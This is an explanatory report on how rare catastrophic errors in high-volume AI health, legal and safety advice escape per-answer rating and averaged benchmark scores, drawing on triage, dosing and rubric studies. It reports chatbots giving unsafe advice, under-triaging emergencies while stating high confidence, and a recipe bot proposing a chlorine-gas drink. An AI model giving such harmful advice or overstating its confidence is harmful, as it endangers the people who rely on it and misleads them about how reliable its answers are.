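# Rare catastrophic errors in high-volume AI advice and the limits of rating answers one by one

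## What a rare catastrophic error is and where it can arise

An AI system that gives medical, legal or safety advice can be right almost every time and still do grave harm regularly, because it answers so many questions. A catastrophic error is an answer that could lead to death, lasting injury or a comparably grave and irreversible loss if someone follows it. Examples include recommending a lethal dose of a drug, telling an asylum seeker that an appeal deadline is a month later than it is, and telling someone to combine two cleaning products that produce a poisonous gas when mixed.

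A hypothetical medication assistant, a chatbot that answers questions about drugs and doses, receives 1,000,000 questions a week. Its assumed error rate, the share of its answers that contain a catastrophic error, is 1 in 10,000, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The assistant therefore gives about 100 catastrophic answers a week, or about one every hour and forty minutes. If experts read a random 1,000 of its answers, each answer has a 0.9999 chance of being free of catastrophic error, so the chance that all of them are is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.90. The experts would find no such error about nine times out of ten, even if they never overlooked one.

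### How many people ask

The volume in the example is small by current standards. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about healthcare, which came to billions of messages a week, and that more than 40 million people asked health questions every day. The number of people asking them each week rose from 230 million in January, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, to more than 300 million by July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

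Microsoft counts health questions rather than the people asking them. *Health Check* (Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah) reports over 50 million a day across Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing search and the Copilot chatbot, and the company's later announcement, *Copilot Health*, raised that to "well over" 50 million. That is at least 350 million questions a week, or 350 times the medication assistant's volume.

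Many health questions leave little room for catastrophe, so multiplying these totals by 1 in 10,000 would not give a count of dangerous answers. In the half a million Copilot conversations that Tolmachev and colleagues analysed, 5.8% of questions were about finding care, insurance or benefits, and 9% were about fitness and lifestyle. But a wrong answer can matter a great deal for the around 40% of questions about symptoms, conditions and treatments, and for the further 10.9% that asked for help interpreting symptoms or test results.

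Experts read very little of this traffic. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses by June. That total is less than 0.1% of the number of health messages that arrive in one week.

OpenAI also runs automated monitors on real conversations, and found that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factuality issue fell by 71% in two months. This figure doesn't show whether the errors became less severe. A response with a wrong publication date counts the same as one that recommends a lethal dose, so two assistants with the same error rate can differ in how much harm their errors cause. The 1 in 10,000 rate in the running example therefore counts only catastrophic errors, and the assistant may also make any number of milder ones.

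### Why the same question gets different answers

ChatGPT, Copilot and the medication assistant all use a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. When a parent asks for a child's dose, the right number may have a probability of 0.9995, and a wrong number may have most of the remaining probability. Nearly every parent then gets the right number, but a few get a wrong one, and the rest of their answer continues from it as smoothly as if it were correct.

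Operators can reduce the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, answers vary in practice. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced most of this variation to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result slightly. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of addition depends on the batch's size, which varies with how many other people are sending requests. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference is enough to change which one the software picks. Thinking Machines also showed how to remove this dependence on batch size, which makes answers to an identical question repeatable, though people seldom word a question identically.

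Each question therefore has its own question-level risk: the probability that the model gives a catastrophic answer to that question when someone asks it once. The error rate is the average of these risks, weighted by how often people ask each question:

error rate = Σ (share of all questions that are question *q*) × (question-level risk of *q*)

Two assistants can have the same error rate but distribute their errors very differently. In the first, every question carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a catastrophic answer. In the second, one question in 10,000 always gets a catastrophic answer and the rest carry no risk. Both produce about 100 catastrophic answers a week. Repeating a question that got a catastrophic answer would almost never reproduce the error in the first assistant, but always would in the second.

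### Three places where the rarity can lie

A catastrophic error can be rare because the question is rare. Few people take tranylcypromine, an old antidepressant, and fewer still ask whether they can add a cough syrup that contains dextromethorphan. Together, the two drugs can cause serotonin syndrome, a reaction that can kill. If five people a week ask the medication assistant about this combination and it wrongly approves it for four of them, that adds only four errors to a million answers.

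A catastrophic error can also be a rare answer to a common question. A parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. At the usual 15 milligrams per kilogram, the dose is 180 milligrams, and the assistant almost always says so, but once in 2,000 times it says 1,800. If 20,000 parents ask this in a week, about ten of them are told to give ten times the correct dose.

A misplaced decimal point can produce dosing errors of tenfold or more. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* gives the example of adrenaline during resuscitation. The dose is 0.01 millilitres per kilogram of the strong solution into muscle, or 0.1 millilitres per kilogram of a solution ten times weaker into a vein. Giving the larger volume of the stronger solution delivers ten times the intended dose, which can be fatal. The same article cites a British review covering 1993 to 2000 that found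 81 medication-error incidents involving at least 1,144 children, with at least 29 deaths. A wrong dose was the most common type of error. Children are up to three times as likely as adults to experience a medication error, according to *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, which lists complex dose calculations among the possible reasons. These were all human errors, so they are evidence of the harm a tenfold dose can do to a child, but not of how often a language model would suggest one.

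Finally, an ordinary answer can have a rare consequence. Someone with a sore back asks for a painkiller, and the assistant suggests ibuprofen at the standard dose. This is fine for most adults, but it can lead to kidney failure in a person with advanced kidney disease who did not mention it or does not know of it. The missing fact may also be about the product. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* notes that paracetamol drops for infants can be five times as concentrated as the syrup. If a parent has those drops, a volume that is correct for the syrup becomes a fivefold overdose.

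Missing facts are common in health questions. Tolmachev and colleagues found that 1 in 7 conversations about symptoms and managing conditions were on behalf of someone else, often a child, an ageing parent or a partner, whose history the person typing may only partly know. Linking the chatbot to medical records helps, but OpenAI warns users that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, for example when a medication stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. An assistant can also ask about kidney disease before it recommends anything, or name the people who should avoid the drug, but doing this for every condition in every answer would make the advice hard to find.

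These cases overlap. For instance, an odd phrasing of a common question may make a rare wrong answer much more likely. The 1 in 10,000 rate in the running example covers errors that a well-informed expert could recognise from the question and the answer. Any harm that arises from facts nobody mentioned is in addition to that rate.

### How people and programs rate single answers

The standard way to check an assistant is per-sample rating, in which a rater scores one answer to one question at a time and the developer averages the scores. In medicine, the rater usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached. HealthBench Professional, a test that OpenAI uses, has 525 cases drawn from the questions clinicians ask, each with its own rubric developed by physicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) includes it in a wider set of medical tests and reports the result as a single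 length-adjusted score from 0 to 100. An automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers, often replaces the human rater because it is cheap and fast.

Developers use the same kind of judgement to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to assign each answer a number *r*. The method usually assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), so they split evenly when the numbers are equal and nearly all choose the same answer when the gap is large. Further training then makes the original model more likely to give answers with high numbers and less likely to give answers with low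 ones.

Rubrics can supply the training signal directly. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelled from "Essential" to "Pitfall", for each medical or scientific question, and the resulting score served as the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) explains how the reward is calculated. An automated grader marks each criterion as present or absent. The answer earns the weight of every desirable criterion it meets and every undesirable one it avoids, and the reward is the sum of these weights divided by the total of all weights.

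For the paracetamol question, a rubric might give 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for the daily maximum and 2 for saying when to call a doctor, with a penalty item of 10 for exceeding the safe dose. An answer that doesn't exceed the safe dose earns those 10 points, so one that omits only when to call a doctor scores (5 + 3 + 10) / 20, or 0.9. Every weight in the datasets that Mahmoud and colleagues used was positive, so the part of the formula for undesirable content never applied.

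In all these procedures, a rater judges one answer to one question, which limits the errors the rater can find. A rater can catch an error on a rare question if the question is in the sample and the rater knows about the interaction. A rater can catch a tenfold dose only by reading the particular answer that contains it. Reading a correct answer to the same question tells the rater very little about the one parent in 2,000. In the case of the kidney patient, the rater can object that the answer failed to ask about kidney disease, but cannot tell from the text that this person has it.

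### Apparent, rated and actual harm

Harm can mean three things. Apparent harm is how dangerous an answer looks to a reader. Rated harm is the score that a rater or an automated grader gives it. Actual harm is what happens to the person. A reply recommending 1,800 milligrams for the 12-kilogram child may be friendly and well organised, and may include a reminder to call a doctor if the fever lasts. It looks harmless, so a rater who does not redo the multiplication may give it a good score, but a child who gets that dose every six hours could suffer liver failure. An answer can also look more dangerous than it is. A large dose of morphine looks alarming but can be right for a cancer patient who has taken opioids for months.

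User satisfaction mostly measures how good an answer looks. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June and found that nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. But people who ask for a dose because they do not know it would have trouble noticing a wrong answer.

Users can rate a chatbot much lower once they know how its advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) told 200 people which features a product must have, then had them choose products with a chatbot's help. Users of a version trained on ratings given right after a conversation scored it 3.74 out of 5 when they had made their decision, but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met the requirement. Their first ratings had no significant correlation with how well they had actually done.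 A version trained on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account scored 3.69 at the time of the decision and 3.71 afterward.

The size of the drop does not carry over to medicine, because the chatbots were small models selling products such as televisions, and a physician with a rubric foresees consequences better than a shopper does. But a physician who rates advice before anyone has acted on it still faces the same difficulty of having to predict its consequences. Liang and colleagues could also reveal the outcome within minutes, whereas an injury from bad medical advice may take months to appear.

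Harm also depends on what happens after the answer. A pharmacist may query the dose, or the parent may notice that it would take most of the bottle. The example therefore gives 100 catastrophic answers a week, not 100 deaths, and does not specify how many lead to injury. Such checks are not always available. OpenAI reports that seven in ten healthcare conversations in ChatGPT in the United States take place outside normal clinic hours.

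When injury does follow, the answer behind it can be hard to recover. In August 2025 doctors published the case of a 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT before changing his diet. Three months after the change, he arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. He had poisoned himself with sodium bromide he bought online. He had taken it in place of table salt after asking the chatbot how to remove chloride from his diet, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, but his doctors could not verify the exchange. Without a record of the exchange, nobody can say whether the chatbot recommended bromide as food, mentioned it in another context such as cleaning, or gave a reply that would not have harmed most readers.

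## How often severe errors occur in medical, legal and safety advice

A chatbot may have contributed to a serious injury in the bromide poisoning case, but a single case cannot establish how often this happens. Nobody knows how many other people asked ChatGPT about replacing salt and got a sensible reply, or how many similar poisonings doctors never traced to a chatbot. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* that hardly anyone is likely to search a patient's chat history after a catastrophic outcome.

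Researchers can count both kinds of error by asking a chatbot a fixed set of questions and judging every answer. In most of the medical tests described below, between 3% and 25% of answers were potentially harmful, while the medication assistant's assumed rate of catastrophic errors is 0.01%. Much of this gap comes from the choice of questions and what each test counts as harm. The tests therefore don't show whether catastrophic errors are as rare as 1 in 10,000 in ordinary use.

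### Cases that doctors refer to specialists

The most detailed test of potential harm is NOHARM, which Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) describe in *First, do NOHARM*. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. Three physicians sampled a database of 4,356 consultations, looking for cases with enough detail and clinical significance. They changed details that might identify a patient and sent 149 candidate cases to specialists. The final test has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and 1,000 variants that differ in ways that should not affect the advice.

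For each case, eight language models proposed both sensible and harmful actions a physician might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. After duplicates were merged, 4,249 actions remained. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, which gave 12,747 ratings. A 9 means omitting the action could cause severe harm, a 1 means carrying it out could cause severe harm, and scores from 4 to 6 mark actions of uncertain value. An answer has potential for severe harm only if it omits an action that all three physicians rated 9 or recommends one that all three rated 1. An automated grader compares each answer with the list, and its judgments agreed with physicians' about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

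One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction.

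Wu and colleagues' main comparison covers 20 general models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before they answer. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. In an earlier version of the test, which covered 31 models, up to 22.2% of cases had potential for severe harm, and 76.6% of severe errors were omissions. The two versions tested different sets of models, so the higher maximum rate in the later one isn't evidence that models became more dangerous.

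Omissions make it harder to say which errors are catastrophic. A recommendation to take a lethal dose endangers anyone who follows it, but an answer that leaves out an urgent referral is dangerous only if the reader treats it as complete. The grader was also strict, and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange without prompting, but a patient who gets the same answer may not know that a step is missing.

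These rates are higher than the rate over everyday questions because a primary care physician had already decided that each patient needed a specialist's opinion, and the researchers then chose the clinically significant cases. Few questions to a medication assistant are like these cases. Suppose that one in 1,000 is as hard as a NOHARM case and the others carry no risk. The assistant would then receive 1,000 hard questions a week. At a rate of 2.9% it would give 29 answers with potential for severe harm, and at 24.6% it would give 246. The running example's figure of 100 catastrophic errors falls within this range. If one question in 100 were this hard, the range would be 290 to 2,460. The rate in ordinary use therefore depends heavily on how often people ask hard questions, which NOHARM was not designed to measure.

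The physicians rated what could happen if someone followed the advice. No patient was treated on the basis of a model's answer, so the researchers did not observe any injuries. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their rates as rates of clinical events.

Like NOHARM, *NPCBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a high rate of major errors on difficult consultations. It tested models on 103 consultations about nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score, yet 14.6% of its responses met the criteria for a major error. An automated grader made these judgements, and it did not always agree with physicians.

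### Everyday health questions

Draelos and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by testing four public chatbots in late 2024 on 222 questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. For each question, one physician judged all four answers without knowing which chatbot wrote which. An answer counted as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.5% for GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these figures are for older chatbots.

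"Unsafe" covers much more than catastrophic errors. One answer suggested putting diluted tea tree oil on the eyelids, which can damage the eyes. Others suggested giving water to babies, which can be fatal in the first months of life. That advice would be a catastrophic error for a newborn but harmless for a two-year-old, and the questions often left out the child's age. The physicians most often complained that a chatbot had answered without first asking for information it needed.

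About 43 million people in the United States ask a chatbot a medical question at least once a month. Draelos and colleagues calculate that if even 5% of answers were unsafe, there would be over 2 million unsafe answers a month. This assumes that the study's 222 questions are typical, but the researchers chose only questions that ask for advice, because these have the most potential for harm. They also counted every question once, whereas the error rate in actual use depends more on the questions people ask most often.

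### Emergencies

Triage tests measure how often an AI fails to send someone who needs emergency care to an emergency department, an error that can easily be catastrophic. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched within ChatGPT in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, sex and difficulty in getting care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department now. When D was the only correct answer, it chose a less urgent option in 51.6% of responses.

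That figure comes from just two patients. The researchers described each patient with and without test results, in 16 versions each, and got 64 responses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of them. Of those errors, 28 concerned a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and whose test results pointed to approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and often mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The other five errors concerned a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

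The researchers also tested four emergencies with unmistakable signs: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the other 64 responses lowers the share of under-triaged emergencies from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses in actual use, because that also depends on how often people with each condition consult it.

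The answer format also affects how often models under-triage. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same descriptions of the two patients to six leading models, though not to ChatGPT Health. With the original wording and a choice of four letters, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. Under-triage rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely. It fell to 21% when they kept the rewritten descriptions but asked for a single letter.

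Every free-text answer counted as an error recommended same-day medical care. The automated graders assigned these answers to the lettered option for 24 to 48 hours because the answers did not directly tell the patient to go to the emergency department. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the patient should check, such as a blood sugar reading. A patient who follows that advice may learn within minutes that they need emergency care, but one who remembers only to see a doctor today may wait for an appointment. Because the models wrote a new answer for each format, Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how graders scored it.

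The asthma case still matters, whatever the overall rate, because anyone with similar symptoms might get similar advice. ChatGPT Health gave nearly the same inadequate advice in almost every version of the case, and the six models also did poorly on it when the description left out test results. However, a physician who reviewed some of the answers disagreed that this patient had to go to an emergency department at once.

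A chatbot's stated confidence gives users little warning of such errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They also reported high confidence in 95.6% of all answers that included a confidence rating.

### Errors that many models share

Dangerous errors can cluster on particular questions across many models, as they did in the case of the asthma patient. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 text-only multiple-choice questions about radiology. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if someone acted on them, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error.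 When the models saw only the question and its options, 12.0% of their answers were high-risk errors.

On one question, 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error. More than half of the models made one on each of the 15 worst questions. Those 15 questions made up 7.5% of the test but accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors.

Asking the same model again rarely helped. Wind and colleagues sampled repeated answers from eight of the models, usually 20 per question, and used the most common answer to each question. This changed the rate of high-risk errors by less than one percentage point. They also combined models in groups of three and took a majority vote. On about 6% of the questions, all three models in a group chose the same wrong option. These models therefore much more closely resemble the hypothetical assistant that always fails on certain questions than the one whose errors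 fall at random.

Giving the models a short explanation from a clinician reduced high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%, which suggests that missing or misapplied knowledge caused many of them. However, the clinician knew the correct answer when writing the explanation, so a real search for evidence would rarely work as well. When the researchers gave the models passages from a radiology reference site instead, the rate fell only to 9.6%.

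Wind and colleagues' results come from multiple-choice questions in one specialty, and many of the 34 models belong to the same families, so their results are not fully independent. The high-risk label also covers errors that are less than catastrophic. Counting only options that directly support an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation gives a rate of 1.8%, and none of the errors on the 15 worst questions met that stricter definition.

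Chatbots' failures also overlapped somewhat on Draelos and colleagues' everyday questions. The physicians found a problem with all four chatbots' answers to nine of the 222 questions, including how to treat hypothermia and what to do about bleeding in pregnancy. If the chatbots had failed independently, at the rates the physicians recorded, all four would have failed on only about two questions. But on most questions where one chatbot failed, at least one other gave an acceptable answer. Some of the overlap may occur because some questions are hard for any adviser, including a physician.

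Shared errors matter because they make second opinions less useful. Suppose two advisers each give a dangerous answer to 1% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1 question in 10,000, and when one is wrong, someone who consults both will usually notice that they disagree. If they fail on the same questions, both are wrong on 1 question in 100, and the second answer makes the first more convincing.

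Physicians share some mistakes, for example when they all learned from the same outdated guideline, but a mistake that only one physician makes affects only that physician's patients. When a popular AI model consistently gets a question wrong, the mistake affects everyone who asks it. If 500 people a week ask a medication assistant such a question, it gives 500 dangerous answers every week. However, a developer who finds the mistake can correct the answer for everyone at once.

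### Legal advice and household safety

In law, invented court decisions have received much of the attention. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Such errors are discovered because opposing lawyers and judges look up citations. These cases can't be used to estimate how often people get bad advice about a tenancy or a visa and never reach a court.

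In 2024, researchers at Stanford University put about 200 legal questions to professional research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search legal databases before they answer. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of the answers were false or cited a source that did not support them. These tools are now old, and the rate covers errors of every severity. A lawyer who checks an invented citation before filing loses some time, but a wrong deadline can be catastrophic, because a court may refuse to hear a late appeal however strong it is. An asylum seeker without a lawyer may have nobody to notice the mistake.

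A test of catastrophic legal errors would need many questions about deadlines and irreversible steps, worded the way people without lawyers would ask them. The graders would need to know the law where each person lives.

Individual incidents involving household dangers don't give a rate either. In 2023 users trying to get strange recipes from the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave's recipe chatbot entered cleaning products as ingredients. The chatbot produced a recipe for a drink that would give off chlorine gas. This shows that it lacked a basic safeguard, but not how often someone cleaning a bathroom gets dangerous advice. Nor does a screenshot of a chatbot calling a poisonous mushroom edible or telling someone to work on a live circuit show how often such errors occur.

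Rates from medical tests don't carry over to these subjects either. A forager may have only a blurred photograph, and some deadly mushrooms closely resemble edible ones, so a model that can describe a species accurately may still misidentify it. There is also no one like a pharmacist to check the answer before the forager eats the mushroom. But a chatbot can avoid most of the danger by refusing to confirm from a photograph that any wild mushroom is safe to eat. In medicine, saying too little can also be dangerous, as the many omissions in NOHARM suggest.

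### Compared with whom

Every model tested sometimes gives catastrophic answers. Because nobody has access to an adviser that never does, many researchers prefer to compare a chatbot with what people would use in its place, such as a physician, a web search or nothing at all.

Wu and colleagues included recommending nothing as a comparison in NOHARM. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. For a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, even a flawed answer may therefore reduce the risk. But the comparison favours the models, because the cases came from physicians who had already decided that the patient needed help, which made inaction a poor choice from the start. For a healthy adult with a mild cold, doing nothing is usually safe, and almost any severe error would come from the advice itself.

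The earlier version of NOHARM compared models with 10 physicians. For the later version, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources such as web search and medical references, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the plans for completeness and correctness, giving severe errors the most weight. The physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources but still scored lower than leading models working alone, partly because they left out suitable recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them.

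This is evidence that models can write better plans than generalists for difficult written cases, but weaker evidence that they would harm fewer patients. A physician who leaves routine counselling out of a written plan loses points, but might still provide it when seeing the patient. The physicians also could not examine the patient or ask questions, two ways they normally catch their own mistakes.

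Draelos and colleagues emphasise that a patient's own physician often knows the history, can open the medical record and can see how ill the person looks. They expect physicians to give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time but acknowledge that nobody has measured the rate. Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, likewise argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that clinicians still have the advantage in real-world triage.

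A comparison of chatbots with web search has to include the people using them. In a randomised study that Ranji discusses, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave members of the public written medical scenarios. Those who used a chatbot were no better at deciding where to seek care than those who used their usual method, such as a search engine. The chatbots did much better when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People left out important details or did not follow good suggestions, so a model's own error rate poorly predicted how well its users decided. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

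A health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot needs to know whether patients would do better or worse without it. A developer also needs to know the absolute error rate, because an error that a chatbot makes less often than physicians do may still be easy to prevent. A chatbot that makes fewer errors than physicians overall could also make more fatal ones.

The right comparison can also differ between two people who receive the same answer. Suppose the asthma patient reads in ChatGPT Health's answer that seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours is soon enough. This advice may lead to earlier treatment if the patient would otherwise have ignored the wheezing for a week, but it could be fatal if a relative was about to drive them to the emergency department.

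## How average scores hide rare severe harm

Developers usually average thousands of ratings, and a rare catastrophic error can have almost no effect on that average even if every rating is correct. Suppose experts rate the medication assistant's answers from 1 to 5 and, unlike real raters, never miss an error. Its ordinary answers average 4.5, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread) of 0.7. Every catastrophic answer gets a 1, which is 3.5 points below the ordinary average. If 1 in 10,000 answers is catastrophic, these answers lower the overall average by 3.5 / 10,000, or 0.00035 points.

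An average of 1,000 ratings is far too imprecise to reveal such a small drop. Its standard error, the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average, is 0.7 / √1,000, or about 0.022, which is 63 times the size of the drop.

More ratings help only slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. Suppose a developer wants to tell the assistant apart from an otherwise identical one that never makes a catastrophic error. The usual formula for the number of ratings needed from each assistant is:

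n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.7² / 0.00035²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The comparison therefore needs about 63 million ratings for each assistant, so experts would have to rate every answer from both assistants for more than a year. If they looked for catastrophic answers instead, about 30,000 ratings would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

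### A better average with ten times the harm

An average can also favour the more dangerous of two assistants. Suppose the developer tests a friendlier, clearer version of the medication assistant. Its ordinary answers average 4.6, but 1 in 1,000 of its answers contains a catastrophic error. Its overall average is 4.6 − 3.6 / 1,000, or 4.5964, which is almost 0.1 points higher than the original's.

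About 850 ratings of each version would usually be enough to confirm this improvement, but there is a 43% chance that the friendlier version's 850 ratings include no catastrophic answer. If the developer releases the version with the higher average, the number of catastrophic answers rises from 100 to 1,000 a week. The friendlier version would keep the higher average until about 2.8% of its answers were catastrophic, or nearly 28,000 a week.

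### Averaging within one answer

Combining several measures into one score can hide a factual error in a single answer, even before scores are averaged across answers. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes a score for medical answers that gives 30% of the weight to mentioning the right medical terms, 30% to similarity in meaning to a reference answer, 25% to consistency with the reference's facts, and 15% to coverage of listed items. An answer with no credit for factual consistency and full marks for everything else would score 0.75, far above the 0.20 that marks systematic failure.

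Factual consistency has a low weight because the program that checks it often fails to recognise an accurate answer as consistent when the wording differs from the reference. The framework also flags any answer whose factual consistency falls below 0.50, which would catch a contradiction that doesn't show in the total score.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop scattered partial credit from adding up to a respectable score. Each of its 2,500 Chinese medical cases has 30 yes-or-no criteria. An answer earns nothing until it meets 10 of them, about the average for physicians' own answers, and earns more credit for each additional one. Eleven leading models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria but scored between 17.8% and 32.9% with the threshold.

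The threshold penalises incomplete answers more than dangerous ones. An answer that meets 29 criteria and fails only the one about a fatal drug interaction earns 20 of 21 possible points, or 95%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect the severity of errors, and they leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test based on realistic health conversations, scores answers against criteria that can carry positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. But a 10-point penalty for a dangerous statement can be offset by two good features worth 5 points each.

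Training on averaged criteria can produce a model that does well on some criteria and badly on others. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a method that averages the scores for all criteria. On HealthBench, the model scored 43.1% for communication quality but only 12.3% for completeness. Completeness may be harder to achieve, but averaging also lets a model make up for a low completeness score with a high score on something easier.

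Averaging also makes answers look more alike. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared several answers to each of 5,000 HealthBench prompts. The weighted average over all criteria varied less from answer to answer than the score for any single category, such as accuracy or completeness. This is partly inevitable, because an answer's strengths and weaknesses tend to cancel out. But reinforcement learning depends on differences between answers' scores, so averaging reduces the influence of a serious failure in one category on what the model learns.

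An average over raters can hide a danger even when no rater is wrong. Suppose five professionals assess the reply that recommends 1,800 milligrams of paracetamol for a 12-kilogram child. A pharmacist judges its safety and gives it a 1. The other four judge its clarity, tone, length and layout, and each give it a 5, so the average is 4.2. A developer can avoid this by rechecking replies on which raters disagree. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues had people review every response on which an automated judge and the rubric disagreed.

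### Averaging over answers and topics

Feier and colleagues, who work for the healthcare AI company John Snow Labs, tested 11 models on 690 medical scenarios and scored each answer from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored 0 at least once. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, averaged 0.887 and never scored below 0.53.

A single score of 0 lowers an average over 690 scenarios by about 0.0014, roughly half the standard error of Claude's average, so someone who saw only the average could not have noticed it. The reported standard deviation of 0.070 implies that Claude scored 0 on at most three scenarios.

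But a minimum depends on a single answer and tends to fall as a test gets longer. GPT-3.5 Turbo might also have scored 0 if the test had included a few hundred more scenarios, so its higher minimum is weak evidence that it is safer.

Breaking an average score down by topic reveals some of the variation it hides. *MedPsy* (2026) reports an overall HealthBench score of 74.00 for a small medical model, with topic scores ranging from 60.67 for tasks with health data to 81.67 for emergency referrals. But the emergency referral score is also an average, so the model could have answered every emergency fairly well, or given excellent answers to most and useless answers to the rest.

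*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) divides its 2,069 questions more finely, into 30 categories. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.96 for not discouraging essential vaccinations but 0.48 for taking severe allergies into account. Across the six models tested, scores were 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios than in ordinary ones. These models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. A breakdown like this can show which subjects need work, but with about 69 questions per category it would rarely reveal an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

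### How a scale limits the cost of a death

All these scores have a minimum. On the 1 to 5 scale, a rater can't score an answer that recommends a lethal dose below 1, and might also give a 1 to a harmless answer in the wrong language. The lethal answer scores only 3.5 points below an ordinary one, so a developer can restore the average by raising the scores of 35 other answers by a tenth of a point each.

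Weighting questions by their danger lets one severe failure lower the average score more, but the effect is still capped. Wang and colleagues give each question a weight from 1 to 5 according to its clinical risk, so failing a question about a life-threatening emergency lowers a model's score by at most as much as failing five routine ones.

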